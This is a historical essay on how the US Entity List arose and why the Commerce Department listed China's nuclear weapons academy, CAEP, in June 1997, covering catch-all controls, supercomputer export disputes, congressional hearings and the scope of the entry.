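# The China Academy of Engineering Physics on the US Entity List since 1997

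## China's nuclear weapons academy and the origin of the Entity List

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) is the only organisation that designs, develops and tests China's nuclear warheads. On 30 June 1997 the US Commerce Department put CAEP on the Entity List, a public list of foreign parties that may receive specified American goods, software and technology only under licence. For CAEP the requirement covered everything subject to US export rules, including ordinary products that most Chinese buyers could order without a licence.

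The Chinese Communist Party created the organisation in October 1958 as the Ninth Institute, or Ninth Bureau, and soon attached it to the Second Ministry of Machine Building. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), its task was to develop nuclear weapons and build a research and manufacturing base in the western province of Qinghai. Construction of the site, code-named 221, had begun that August. The site was one of the most closely guarded places in China. Visitors now walk through its old workshops, as 王 and 郑 (2026) report in *Once Secret, China's Atomic City Opens Its Doors to History*. After China's first nuclear test, in 1964, the institute moved to Sichuan province, where the leadership hoped foreign powers would not find it. It took its present name in the 1980s and has had its headquarters in the Sichuan city of Mianyang since then. US rules call it the "Chinese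 Academy of Engineering Physics" and list an older name, the Ninth Academy, as an alias.

Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* describes CAEP as the equivalent of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, combined. By 2017 CAEP had as many as 23,000 staff. An establishment of that size buys many goods that are not weapons, such as computers, measuring instruments and vacuum pumps, which makes it difficult to handle with export controls that are based on the product.

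### Controls on the item and controls on the buyer

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* defines "dual-use" items as goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department regulates their export through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In the 1990s, the department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) administered the regulations. It became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in April 2002. The statute behind the regulations expired in August 1994, but President Clinton kept them in force under emergency economic powers.

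Most of these controls depend on the item. An exporter looks up the product on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive goods and technologies, and checks whether it needs a licence for the country of destination. Most products are not listed. In the speech *"Catch All" Controls*, Commerce Department policy analyst Nilsson (2000) put the unlisted share at over 95 percent of US exports. Unlisted products are still "subject to the EAR", meaning that the regulations can apply to them, but they fall into a residual class called EAR99 and normally need no licence. The regulations also apply after goods leave the United States. If a dealer in one foreign country sends an item subject to the EAR to a buyer in another, the shipment is a reexport and can also require a US licence.

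Some controls depend instead on the buyer or the use. They are based on General Prohibition Five, which forbids unlicensed exports and reexports to certain end-users and for certain end-uses described in Part 744 of the EAR. Officials call these "catch-all" controls because they can apply to any product. BIS's *Entity List* gives the example of an EAR99 item that may need no licence for a given country, but does need one if the buyer's entry on the list covers "all items subject to the EAR".

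The United States introduced its first catch-all controls in the early 1980s, for nuclear end-uses. These controls grew in importance as item controls shrank with the end of the Cold War. By Nilsson's figures, Commerce processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999.

### The Iraqi furnaces

A 1990 sale to Iraq showed what could get past the item controls as they loosened. The seller, Consarc Corporation of New Jersey, makes industrial furnaces. Iraqi officials had told the company that they wanted to manufacture artificial hips and knee joints, and its president, Raymond Roberts, thought the equipment was consistent with that purpose, according to JTA's *White House, Fearing Intentions, Blocks Sale of Furnaces to Iraq*. But Milhollin (1990), the director of a non-proliferation research group, told Congress in *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD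 Efforts* that one of the machines, a "skull" furnace, could melt titanium for missile parts and perhaps uranium and plutonium for bomb cores. With the other furnaces in the order, it would have given Iraq a production line far beyond the needs of a maker of artificial limbs.

Consarc had told Commerce about the sale in 1989 and mentioned that the furnace could aid a nuclear programme, but Commerce replied that no licence was necessary. In June 1990, shortly before the shipment, the State Department alerted the Customs Service, which held the goods for twenty days. On 1 July, during the hold, the United States dropped skull furnaces from its control list under an agreement with its allies. The White House blocked the sale on 19 July, when the furnaces were already in their crates, and Commerce sent Consarc a letter requiring it to apply for a licence. Officials told Roberts that they were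 concerned about "the intentions of the end user", not the equipment.

With the furnaces off the control list, the only legal ground left was the catch-all rule for nuclear weapons. Milhollin pointed out that using it did diplomatic damage, because Washington in effect had to declare that Iraq would make atomic bombs with the furnace. Saying the same of Pakistan or Israel would do more damage. The letter also applied only to Consarc. If Iraq had ordered another skull furnace from a different firm the following week, that firm would have needed no licence and the government would probably never have heard of the order.

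This is almost certainly the episode that Odessey (1997), in *Commerce Department Names Names of Weapons Proliferators*, a report for the US Information Agency, gives as the origin of the Entity List. Odessey places it during the Iran–Iraq war, which had ended in 1988, and credits the Commerce Department with stopping the shipment. Milhollin's testimony is more reliable on both points because it is much more detailed and was given two months after the event.

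The White House then announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI) on 13 December 1990. According to Fitzwater (1990), the president's press secretary, it put worldwide controls on 50 chemicals with uses in chemical weapons, set penalties for Americans who knowingly helped missile or chemical weapons programmes, and required licences for exports that might contribute to missiles or to chemical and biological weapons. Exports that might contribute to nuclear weapons already required a licence, so on paper an exporter who knew that a shipment would serve nuclear weapons work at CAEP needed one well before EPCI, and long before 1997.

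For a case like CAEP, EPCI added the idea of publicly naming the buyer. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* quotes a provision of the new scheme on goods for any "publicly listed company, ministry, project, or other entity" engaged in activities of proliferation concern. The government first published a name under it six years later.

### Knowing the customer without the names

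In the meantime, exporters had to work out for themselves which customers were dangerous. Under the catch-all rules, a firm needed a licence if it knew that its product would be used in a weapons programme, and Commerce counted "reason to believe" as knowledge. Guidance issued in December 1993 softened this a little. A firm could accept what a customer told it and had a duty to inquire only if it met a "red flag", a circumstance that should arouse suspicion. It could not protect itself by avoiding bad news. Nilsson's example of a red flag was a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer.

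The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for Congress, recorded industry's complaints about the arrangement. Firms objected that the government was making them do its intelligence work. They argued that criminals would not apply for licences, and that honest companies unaware of the rule would take business from those that followed it. Defenders answered that courts had not interpreted "reason to know" unreasonably broadly, and that no firm appeared to have been penalised for failing to apply.

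That is a fair answer to the fear of prosecution, but not to a further complaint about the other way a licence requirement could arise. Commerce could "inform" a firm that a particular customer was a risk, as it had informed Consarc. The firm then lost the sale, or at least had to apply for a licence, while competitors that had received no letter went on trading with the same customer. Commerce officials admitted to the Office of Technology Assessment that they had sometimes warned firms selectively, and promised to do better.

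The National Association of Manufacturers wanted a public list of all controlled products, countries and end-users, which would put every exporter on the same footing. The Office of Technology Assessment saw the attraction but also several drawbacks. Publishing a name could reveal to a buyer that the United States was watching, and perhaps how. A front company could close and reopen under another name. Some suspicions would turn out to be wrong, and foreign governments might demand proof that Washington could not give without exposing secret sources. The regulations already identified some missile programmes, but the Office thought officials should keep some discretion over which other names to publish. A state laboratory with its own town could not disappear as easily as a trading company in a rented office.

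Eileen Albanese, who directed BXA's Office of Exporter Services, gave much the same reasons when Odessey asked why six years had passed. Intelligence agencies feared for their sources and methods, and the State Department worried about the diplomatic consequences. Meanwhile, exporters were "getting frustrated" because they could not get a timely answer about a customer.

### The procedure of December 1996

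The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, broke the deadlock in December 1996 with guidelines that put the agencies on a timetable. Odessey's report and the Bureau of Export Administration's annual report for fiscal 1997 together give the steps:

1. An exporter asks Commerce whether it needs a licence to ship to a particular foreign party.
2. Commerce spends two or three weeks collecting information about that party.
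3. It sends the information to the Defense, Energy and State departments and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
4. The five agencies, with BXA in the chair, have 14 days to decide whether exports to the party pose an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, nuclear or missile proliferation. If they find such a risk, they decide whether to require a licence for items that would otherwise need none, and whether to publish the name in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. A majority is enough.
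5. An agency that disagrees can take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a body of assistant secretaries that Commerce also chairs.

The majority vote was probably the most important change. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, agencies had decided by consensus on licence applications referred by Commerce until a 1995 executive order, from which the new guidelines borrowed heavily. When every agency must agree, an intelligence or diplomatic objection can delay a decision indefinitely. Under the 1996 procedure, an objecting agency had to persuade two others within a fortnight or argue its case again at a higher level.

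BXA could impose the requirement even where the buyer was "not primarily weapons-related". The agencies did not have to show that a university or an electronics company existed to make weapons, only that American goods might end up in weapons work there.

### Ben-Gurion University and Bharat Electronics

The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) created the list on 3 February 1997 with a short rule, *Entity List* (1997). The rule added Supplement No. 4 to Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and made the parties named there ineligible to receive items subject to the EAR without a licence, "to the extent specified in the supplement", so each entry sets its own scope. The rule took effect on the day it was published. BXA invited no public comment beforehand, on the ground that the rule involved a military and foreign affairs function.

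The supplement listed only Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The restriction applied only to computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the measure of computing power in US export rules at the time). Other exports to the university remained subject to the usual rules.

Bharat Electronics, an Indian company, followed on 16 May. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) required a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", as Odessey reported. The bureau narrowed the entry on 1 October (Federal Register, 1997), and the list that autumn exempted EAR99 items and named only the company's operations in Bangalore and Hyderabad. The agencies had disagreed over naming Bharat. According to Albanese, a majority voted to publish, and the dissenters appealed to a higher level, which upheld the vote.

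BXA gave no reasons in either rule. Albanese told Odessey only that the two parties were involved in activities that might contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. She said the administration hoped bad publicity would lead such parties to change their conduct, and that those that did could come off the list. She also warned exporters not to treat the list as complete, since they still had to know their customers. On 22 May she said there were "more names in the pipeline". On 30 June the Bureau of Export Administration's next *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) added CAEP, along with nuclear and weapons establishments in Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

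## Why the Commerce Department named CAEP in June 1997

The Commerce Department published CAEP's name during a dispute in Congress over American supercomputers. Nuclear testing was coming to an end in the mid-1990s, and weapons laboratories needed another way to check their designs. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) explains that a fast enough computer lets designers test a device by simulation instead of exploding it. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), then director of Los Alamos, recalls leading a delegation from the laboratory to Mianyang in October 1994. His CAEP hosts told him they were working out how to maintain their weapons without tests. China held its last test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty later that year.

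### The relaxation of 1995

On 6 October 1995 President Clinton announced a broad relaxation of controls on computer exports. The Bureau of Export Administration put the change into effect in January 1996 with a rule that sorted countries into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Computers that needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, South Africa, South America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
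| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, most of the Middle East | Above 7,000 MTOPS for any buyer; above 2,000 MTOPS for military or proliferation-related buyers and uses |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Almost all |

For scale, a good desktop computer in 1997 ran at roughly 200 MTOPS, according to Diamond in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*. Under President Bush, exporting a computer to Russia or China required a licence if it ran faster than 12.5 MTOPS.

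A company could sell a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a Chinese university without a licence, but needed one to sell to a missile factory. The seller decided whether the buyer was civilian. If it decided so, it shipped the computer and kept a record of the buyer's name, the intended use, the speed and the price. The government received no application, so it could not object before the computer was shipped.

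The administration argued that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be on sale worldwide within two years, making controls on them futile. It relied heavily on a Stanford University study. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later examined that study, and one of its directors, Harold Johnson, presented the results at a hearing in September 1998. According to the hearing record (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999), the study had no empirical evidence that such machines were beyond control. It had also not assessed what countries of concern could do with them, although its terms of reference required this. The Energy Department completed an assessment of the nuclear risks only in June 1998, and found that the weapons programmes of China, India and Pakistan could benefit from such computers. The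 administration had therefore eased the controls more than two years before it had properly assessed how useful these computers would be to a laboratory like CAEP.

### American machines in Russia and China

In January 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought five American supercomputers for its nuclear weapons laboratories, four from Silicon Graphics and one from IBM. Milhollin (1997), in *Supercomputer Export Controls*, told a House committee that the Silicon Graphics machines had gone to Chelyabinsk-70, roughly the Russian equivalent of Livermore, and the IBM equipment to Arzamas-16, the equivalent of Los Alamos. Diamond reports that the laboratories had obtained the computers under the guise of modelling soil and water pollution.

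Neither company had a licence. Silicon Graphics delivered its machines in the autumn of 1996, at about the time the administration was turning down requests from IBM and Hewlett-Packard to sell similar ones to the same ministry. RFE/RL's *U.S. Lists 13 As Makers Of Mass Destruction Weapons* (1997) reports Silicon Graphics' defence that it had not known Chelyabinsk-70 was a weapons laboratory. Milhollin thought this was no defence, since the rules obliged the seller to find out.

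China had bought more machines than Russia, though cheaper ones. Commerce counted 46 sales to China between January 1996 and March 1997, worth $17.5 million, and eight to Russia, worth $19 million. By September 1997 the Chinese total had reached 77, the most of any country in the third tier, and the sellers had shipped all the machines without an individual licence.

Most of the controversy concerned one of the 46, a computer of about 6,000 MTOPS that Silicon Graphics shipped to the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the spring of 1996. The Academy is separate from CAEP and runs much of China's civilian research. Milhollin told the House committee that it had also helped to develop the DF-5, a missile that can reach the United States, and had worked on uranium enrichment. The Academy advertised its new computer as open to "all the major scientific and technological institutes across China", and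 Milhollin concluded that any Chinese weapons designer could use it over the network. That might well include designers at CAEP, but he offered no evidence that any had used it. None of the sales then in dispute was to CAEP itself.

### The hearing of 11 June 1997

Senator Thad Cochran, a Mississippi Republican, took up these sales at a subcommittee hearing on 11 June, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997). The main witness was William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce who oversaw BXA.

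Cochran asked whether an honest exporter could get a list of the military buyers in China. Reinsch replied that a company could ask about a particular customer, and that Commerce had begun to publish names, though so far only the two in Israel and India. Cochran said the practical result was "to put the exporters on the honor system".

Reinsch thought this overstated. Commerce had met the six or seven companies that made such computers, explained which signs to look for, and invited questions. Most had recognised the Russian laboratories for what they were and applied for licences, which the government declined to approve. "It wasn't very hard to figure it out," he said, though one company had apparently not understood the guidance.

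The Russian case shows that most sellers were careful, but it is little reassurance about China. Chelyabinsk-70 was one of the best-known weapons laboratories in the world, and a large American company still sold it four supercomputers. An academy of "engineering physics" in Sichuan would have been much easier to mistake for a civilian customer. Reinsch also conceded that it was hard to tell soldiers from civilians in China because the army had interests in businesses such as hotels and restaurants.

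Cochran then asked whether any of the computers had helped to improve China's nuclear weapons. Reinsch answered that he had "no evidence" of it. He said he was very confident about all but two of the machines, and that his officials were looking further into the buyers of those two. He based his confidence on the kind of customer, not on inspections of the computers. Johnson told the senators the following year that China had not allowed American officials to check machines after delivery, and that such checks generally showed only where a computer was, not what it was doing. Reinsch was probably right that he had no evidence, but the government had few ways to find any that existed.

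On 1 July the press reported another case, in which a computer made by Sun Microsystems had ended up at the Chinese army's National University of Defense Technology in Changsha. Diamond gives the destination as a weapons laboratory of the Academy of Sciences, reached through a Hong Kong company. Milhollin later identified the recipient more specifically as the university, after China had agreed in September to return the computer. He says Sun disclosed the diversion only when Commerce, under pressure from the House committee, asked the company about its exports.

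Reinsch also promised at the hearing that Commerce would publish a much longer list, including Chinese names, "within the next week or so". He added that he and Mitchel Wallerstein, the Defense Department's witness, had been trying to get this information out for a long time, but that the decision was not theirs alone. The list appeared 19 days after the hearing.

The sale to Chelyabinsk-70 cannot have prompted the creation of the list as a whole, although RFE/RL reported that it did, because the White House had settled the procedure for publishing names in December 1996, a month before Mikhailov's announcement. RFE/RL's report that the Russian and Chinese purchases had led Congress to press for the names is much more plausible. On 19 June, between the hearing and the listing, the House voted 332 to 88 to tighten the computer rules. This pressure probably explains why the names came out in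 June better than it explains why CAEP was among them, since any serious list of Chinese weapons establishments would have included it.

### The stated grounds

The Bureau of Export Administration's rule of 30 June gives no reason for naming CAEP in particular. It explains what the Entity List is for and lists the new entries.

The department gave reasons for the group as a whole in a Bureau of Export Administration fact sheet, *BXA Facts Entities* (1997). In a statement printed there, Reinsch said the government had determined the listed parties to be "involved in developing weapons of mass destruction" or the missiles that deliver them. According to the fact sheet, the agencies that reviewed the cases also found an "unacceptable risk" that goods sold to these parties would be used in banned proliferation work, either directly or by diversion. Commerce gave the same two grounds for CAEP,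 Israel's reactor centre at Dimona and a rare-earths company in India, and published no evidence for any of them.

"Proliferation" usually means the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them, so it is an odd word for what CAEP does. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in March 1992, recognises it as one of five nuclear-weapon states. The treaty forbids those five to help other countries get nuclear weapons and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament, but it does not outlaw their existing weapons or prohibit CAEP from designing warheads for the Chinese army.

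The American export rules used "proliferation" more broadly. The computer rule of January 1996 already treated nuclear and missile work in any third-tier country, including China and Russia, as a proliferation end-use. The fact sheet's wording also covered developing the weapons, whether or not the developer passed anything on.

Commerce listed CAEP as much to avoid helping a rival's weapons programme as to stop the bomb from spreading, and the Russian entries support this reading. Commerce listed Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16 on the same day as CAEP and required a licence for the same range of goods. Russia, like China, is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and the complaint was that its laboratories would use American computers on Russia's own arsenal. Wallerstein had told Cochran that his department did not support the export of any computer that would assist Russian nuclear weapons design,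 or even the safety of the weapons.

Some online accounts instead say that Commerce listed CAEP because it had worked with Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratories, which enriched uranium for the Pakistani bomb. No primary source for this has come to light. The rule and the fact sheet list the Khan laboratory separately, under Pakistan, and do not connect it to CAEP. In news coverage that week, neither RFE/RL nor *Sites in 5 Countries Identified with Weapons Proliferation* (Odessey, 1997) mentions a connection. Someone may have inferred one from seeing both names in the same document.

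CAEP's work designing China's warheads was enough to meet the published test for listing. Concern about Pakistan may also have played a part. Hecker writes that some Chinese nuclear assistance to Pakistan was still going on in 1994, and that much of Washington worried about Chinese links to Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes. But he is writing about China in general and does not tie the worry to the listing. The agencies may have held secret intelligence about CAEP and Pakistan, but they would not have needed it to list CAEP.

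### American scientists at CAEP

While Commerce was preparing to restrict sales to CAEP, another part of the government was paying American weapons scientists to work with it. In July 1994 the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up exchanges between Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), written by the manager of Sandia's part in the exchanges, names CAEP as the main partner.

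The Americans had several motives. Hecker wanted to know whether China's nuclear materials were secure, after seeing the disorder in Russia's weapons complex when the Soviet Union collapsed. The Americans could also learn from their visits, and according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what they found out about the tunnels at China's test site later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

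CAEP wanted a wider programme. In 1994 it gave Hecker a list of topics that included computational physics and the physics of shock waves, both useful in weapons design. The State Department limited the work to arms control, non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials, and no American money went to China.

American weapons laboratories were working with CAEP around the time Commerce listed it. In June 1997 Livermore and Los Alamos began an atmospheric modelling project to help verify the test ban, together with CAEP's Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing. Commerce named that institute in the CAEP entry the same month. In August Sandia and Los Alamos held a workshop at the institute's offices on how American weapons scientists help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. Prindle quotes a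 CAEP representative who wanted a similar role in China: "We are the nuclear weapons experts in China who know the critical technologies."

The State, Defense and Energy departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency all sat on the group that supervised the exchanges. The same four, with Commerce, made up the panel that decided on names for the Entity List. This overlap suggests that the agencies knew about the exchanges when they listed CAEP. They seem to have seen no contradiction in talking to CAEP's scientists about safeguards while making it harder for CAEP to buy American equipment.

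Congress was less comfortable with the arrangement. A House committee under Christopher Cox examined the exchanges as part of a wider inquiry into Chinese espionage, and they stopped after its report came out in 1999. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua 1999), written at Livermore, discusses the committee's treatment of the exchanges.

### The computer rules of November 1997

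The list did not satisfy the private campaigners who had wanted one. Milhollin called it a "baby step" that came too late, according to RFE/RL. The list left the 1995 computer rules unchanged. Sellers now had to treat CAEP as a weapons establishment, but they still had to judge for themselves every Chinese customer that Commerce had not named.

The House had voted in June to take that judgement away from the companies. The Senate rejected a similar amendment by Cochran and the Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin, and voted 72 to 17 to keep the existing system and commission a study from the GAO. The White House warned that the House measure would create a "bureaucratic logjam". Milhollin answered that companies had sold only 91 such machines to the whole third tier between early 1996 and the spring of 1997, which he put at two a week.

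The House version largely prevailed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997, required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. The US government then had ten days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. The act also required Commerce to check on every such computer after delivery, but checks in China needed the Chinese government's permission, which it had so far refused.

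## What the 1997 entry said and how it was meant to work

The Bureau of Export Administration listed CAEP in a single sentence on page 35334 of the 1997 Federal Register. The sentence gives the academy's name and one alias, "Ninth Academy", followed by 15 institutes and other units. Thirteen of the units are in or near Mianyang, and the other two are in Beijing and Shanghai. The sentence ends with the scope of the licence requirement, "all items subject to the EAR". The rule took effect on publication and made no exception for goods already on their way.

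### The academy and its institutes

| Unit named in the entry | Place | Its work |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM) | Beijing | Theory, modelling and simulation of nuclear warheads |
| Southwest Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry | Mianyang | Nuclear physics, radiochemistry and plasma physics, with two research reactors and several accelerators |
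| Southwest Institutes of Explosives and Chemical Engineering; Materials; Chemical Materials | Mianyang area | – |
| Southwest Institutes of General Designing and Assembly; Environmental Testing; Machining Technology | Mianyang area | – |
| Southwest Institutes of Structural Mechanics; Fluid Physics; Electronic Engineering; Applied Electronics | Mianyang area | – |
| Research and Applications of Special Materials Factory | Mianyang area | – |
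| Southwest Computing Center | Mianyang area | – |
| High Power Laser Laboratory | Shanghai | – |

The entry does not explain what any of these units do. The description of IAPCM comes from Hecker, who visited it twice in 1994. The description of the nuclear physics institute comes from *Mianyang / Zitong*, a site profile by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The profile also describes an "Institute 905" outside Mianyang that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, but identifies it only by number, so it is hard to match to a name in the entry. For the units marked with a dash, the name is the main clue to their work. Some of the names are good clues because a warhead builder needs explosives, machining and assembly.

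The names matter because an exporter usually checks the name on the order against the list. Nothing in the name of a high-power laser laboratory in Shanghai suggests CAEP or nuclear weapons. IAPCM seemed even less connected to weapons. Hecker found that its director had studied applied mathematics in Berlin, that its head of computational physics had spent a year at Yale, and that some of its scientists had recently attended a meeting of the American Physical Society. A computer salesman who met them there would have had little reason to suspect that they worked on warheads. CAEP could also deal with foreign companies directly. Its director could approve collaborations with them and needed permission from above only when foreign officials were involved.

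Several similar names added to the confusion. CAEP is separate from both the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. A chart in Prindle's article labels CAEP the "Ninth Academy" and IAPCM the "Ninth Institute", although "Ninth Institute" was once the name of the whole organisation. Of these two names, the entry gives only "Ninth Academy".

The 1997 entry gives the Ninth Academy as another name for CAEP, using "aka", and lists subordinate institutes, which are parts of CAEP with their own staff and work, after "including". The word "including" suggests that the requirement also applied to parts of CAEP that the entry did not name, but an exporter with an order from one of those would have had to discover the connection without help. BXA worded the Russian entry on the same page more broadly, to cover any other institute in two named towns that was associated with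 the atomic ministry, so the address alone was a warning. The CAEP entry has no such clause for Mianyang.

Later versions of the entry list the institutes as aliases of the academy. This suits screening software, which matches text, but it obscures the academy's structure and can produce nonsensical names. For example, OpenSanctions' *Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics*, a database page built on US screening data, gives "all of preceding located in or near Mianyang, Sichuan Province" as one of CAEP's other names.

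It is hard to say how complete the 1997 list of units was. A recent Sasakawa Peace Foundation study of Chinese warhead production counts 15 research institutes on CAEP's recruitment website. The 1997 entry also lists 15 units, but one is a factory, and the two lists need not match.

### What the licence requirement covered

The entry covered "all items subject to the EAR", the widest scope possible, which included instruments as common as oscilloscopes. Nuclear weapons programmes used oscilloscopes in the 1950s and 1960s, but by the 1990s manufacturers needed them to test consumer products. According to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Section 744.2)*, a chapter of a BXA report to Congress, the main nuclear supplier countries agreed to free most oscilloscopes from control for all but the most sensitive destinations. The change took effect on 6 August 1997, five weeks after the listing. An American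 company still needed a licence to send an oscilloscope to CAEP, because the entry's licence requirement depended on the buyer.

Whoever ships the item has to apply: the American exporter in a direct sale, the foreign seller in a reexport.

The 1997 text is less clear about whether a Chinese university needs a licence to hand its American computer to CAEP, since the computer stays in China. The rule that created the list might cover this case because it makes listed parties ineligible to "receive" items without a licence, but both that rule and the June rule otherwise mention only exports and reexports. BIS, the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration, now expressly includes transfers within a country.

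Exporters could not use a licence exception either. Under the EAR, the agency issues a licence on application, while an exception lets a company ship a controlled item without applying if it meets set conditions. Computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS reached civilian buyers in China this way. The proposal for these rules in the Federal Register (1995) describes exceptions as a release from requirements that arise from the control list, which are based on the item and the country. The requirement for CAEP arose from the buyer's identity, so on this reading an exception could not remove it. The two rules of February and June 1997 do not state this explicitly. By 2003 the Export Administration Regulations did, and allowed exceptions only for certain aircraft safety items going to listed Indian and Pakistani parties.

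The entry set no standard of its own for judging applications. Under the February rule, officials were to use the standards already in Part 744, which for a nuclear weapons laboratory almost certainly meant those for nuclear end-uses. The report to Congress gives four factors:

- the stated end-use
- the item's significance for nuclear purposes, and whether the buyer could get it elsewhere
- any assurances against nuclear use
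- the recipient country's record on non-proliferation

Under the 2003 text of the Export Administration Regulations, officials also consider intelligence on the importing country's nuclear intentions. These tests fit a country suspected of seeking nuclear weapons better than they fit China, which openly had them. CAEP would have done badly on most of the tests, but none required a refusal. Officials might well have approved the export of a harmless product that a dozen countries sold.

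The agencies could still approve a sale to CAEP, with or without conditions. Wallerstein said the Defense Department sometimes recommended approval with conditions. The listing applied only to what CAEP received, so it did not stop Americans from buying from CAEP.

Joint work also continued. Prindle describes plans for a 1998 demonstration of ways to guard nuclear material, in which CAEP would take part and the American laboratories would provide alarm sensors, a computer and software. The host was the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a research institute outside Beijing that was not on the 1997 list.

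### Two computers and two customers

Suppose an American company makes a desktop computer rated at 200 MTOPS and a larger machine rated at 4,400. A civilian university in China and the Southwest Computing Center each order both.

| Order | Before 30 June 1997 | From 30 June 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop for the university | No licence | No licence |
| 4,400-MTOPS machine for the university | No licence, but the seller keeps a record | The same |
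| Desktop for the Southwest Computing Center | Licence only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that it will serve nuclear weapons work | Licence |
| 4,400-MTOPS machine for the Southwest Computing Center | Licence if the seller recognises a military or nuclear weapons buyer or use; otherwise only a record | Licence |

Nothing changed for the university until Congress passed its notification rule that November. For the computing centre, the law already required a licence in both cases if the seller understood who the customer was. After the listing, the seller no longer had to make that judgement. A company that received the order in May might honestly have thought the centre did weather forecasts, but in July it had to apply for a licence regardless of what it thought, even for the desktop.

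### Putting exporters on notice

The government meant the listing to slow China's weapons programme. An exporter that saw CAEP on the list would either drop the sale or apply for a licence, which the agencies could refuse after examining the order. Without the sale, CAEP would have to do without the item, or get it later and at a higher price.

Publishing the name was probably the most effective part of the entry. In the Bureau of Export Administration's fact sheet, Reinsch said the list "puts exporters on notice". Silicon Graphics had claimed ignorance about Chelyabinsk-70. After 30 June, no company could plausibly claim ignorance about an order placed in the name of CAEP or one of the 15 units.

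But CAEP could use another name. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing on 11 June, Reinsch said that in China's place he would set up a front company in the United States, buy a computer there, run the calculations and send the results to China. The computer would never leave the country, so its sale would not be an export. He also recalled cases from the 1980s in which officials went to look for an exported computer and found an empty building, or discovered that the buyer was only a mail drop.

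Reinsch offered some reassurance about large machines, saying that they need regular service, so the manufacturer usually stays in contact with the customer and knows whether the computer is still there. That is a fair point about the 4,400-MTOPS machine, but it doesn't apply to desktops.

The list was also incomplete, as BXA reminded exporters in *The Entity List* (1997), a notice of 1 October that repeats the CAEP entry unchanged. A company could easily make the mistake of treating every unlisted Chinese buyer as safe.

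### Would the agencies refuse?

The next step depended on whether officials would refuse applications. Reinsch told the senators that the refusal rate for China had tripled over several years, and that Commerce had approved no computer above 7,000 MTOPS for any buyer there. Cochran was less impressed, because the government approved more than 95 percent of all licence requests.

Milhollin later told a commission, in *Testimony of Gary Milhollin*, that Commerce had approved more than $15 billion of strategically sensitive exports to China between 1988 and 1998, including equipment that can be used to design nuclear weapons and machine their parts. This is a serious criticism of the licensing system, but the figure covers the whole country and mostly predates the listing. An application that named China's nuclear weapons academy was much easier to refuse, and many companies would probably not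 have bothered to submit one.

### Would refusals slow CAEP down?

Wallerstein, answering for the Defense Department, said that well-targeted and strictly enforced controls "dramatically slow the pace of proliferation" and raise its cost. As evidence, he cited President Kennedy's 1963 prediction that more than 20 countries would be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The prediction had not come true, and Wallerstein gave export controls part of the credit.

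That argument is about countries seeking their first bomb. CAEP had built China's first bomb more than thirty years earlier. By 1997 it had also finished testing a newer generation of warheads, and refusing it a computer could not undo those tests. According to a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, a test in October 1994 proved the main principles of warheads suitable for missiles that carry several.

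The 1997 entry might still have slowed what came next. Hecker thought CAEP's facilities "quite primitive" in 1994, although its scientists had followed American, Russian and French plans for a time without nuclear tests. An organisation in that position has a lot to buy, and having to find a substitute or a middleman for every American instrument takes time and money, even if it succeeds. This is the best argument for requiring a licence for everything, and it holds even if the requirement doesn't stop CAEP from getting a particular supercomputer.

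Reinsch thought computer exports were almost impossible to control anyway. In 1992 the government had treated a machine of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. Five years later, shops were selling faster ones for less than $2,000. He told the senators that 40 Pentium processors would provide 6,000 or 7,000 MTOPS. At that rate, 25 to 30 processors would match the 4,400-MTOPS machine in the example, and the university could have bought them without a licence.

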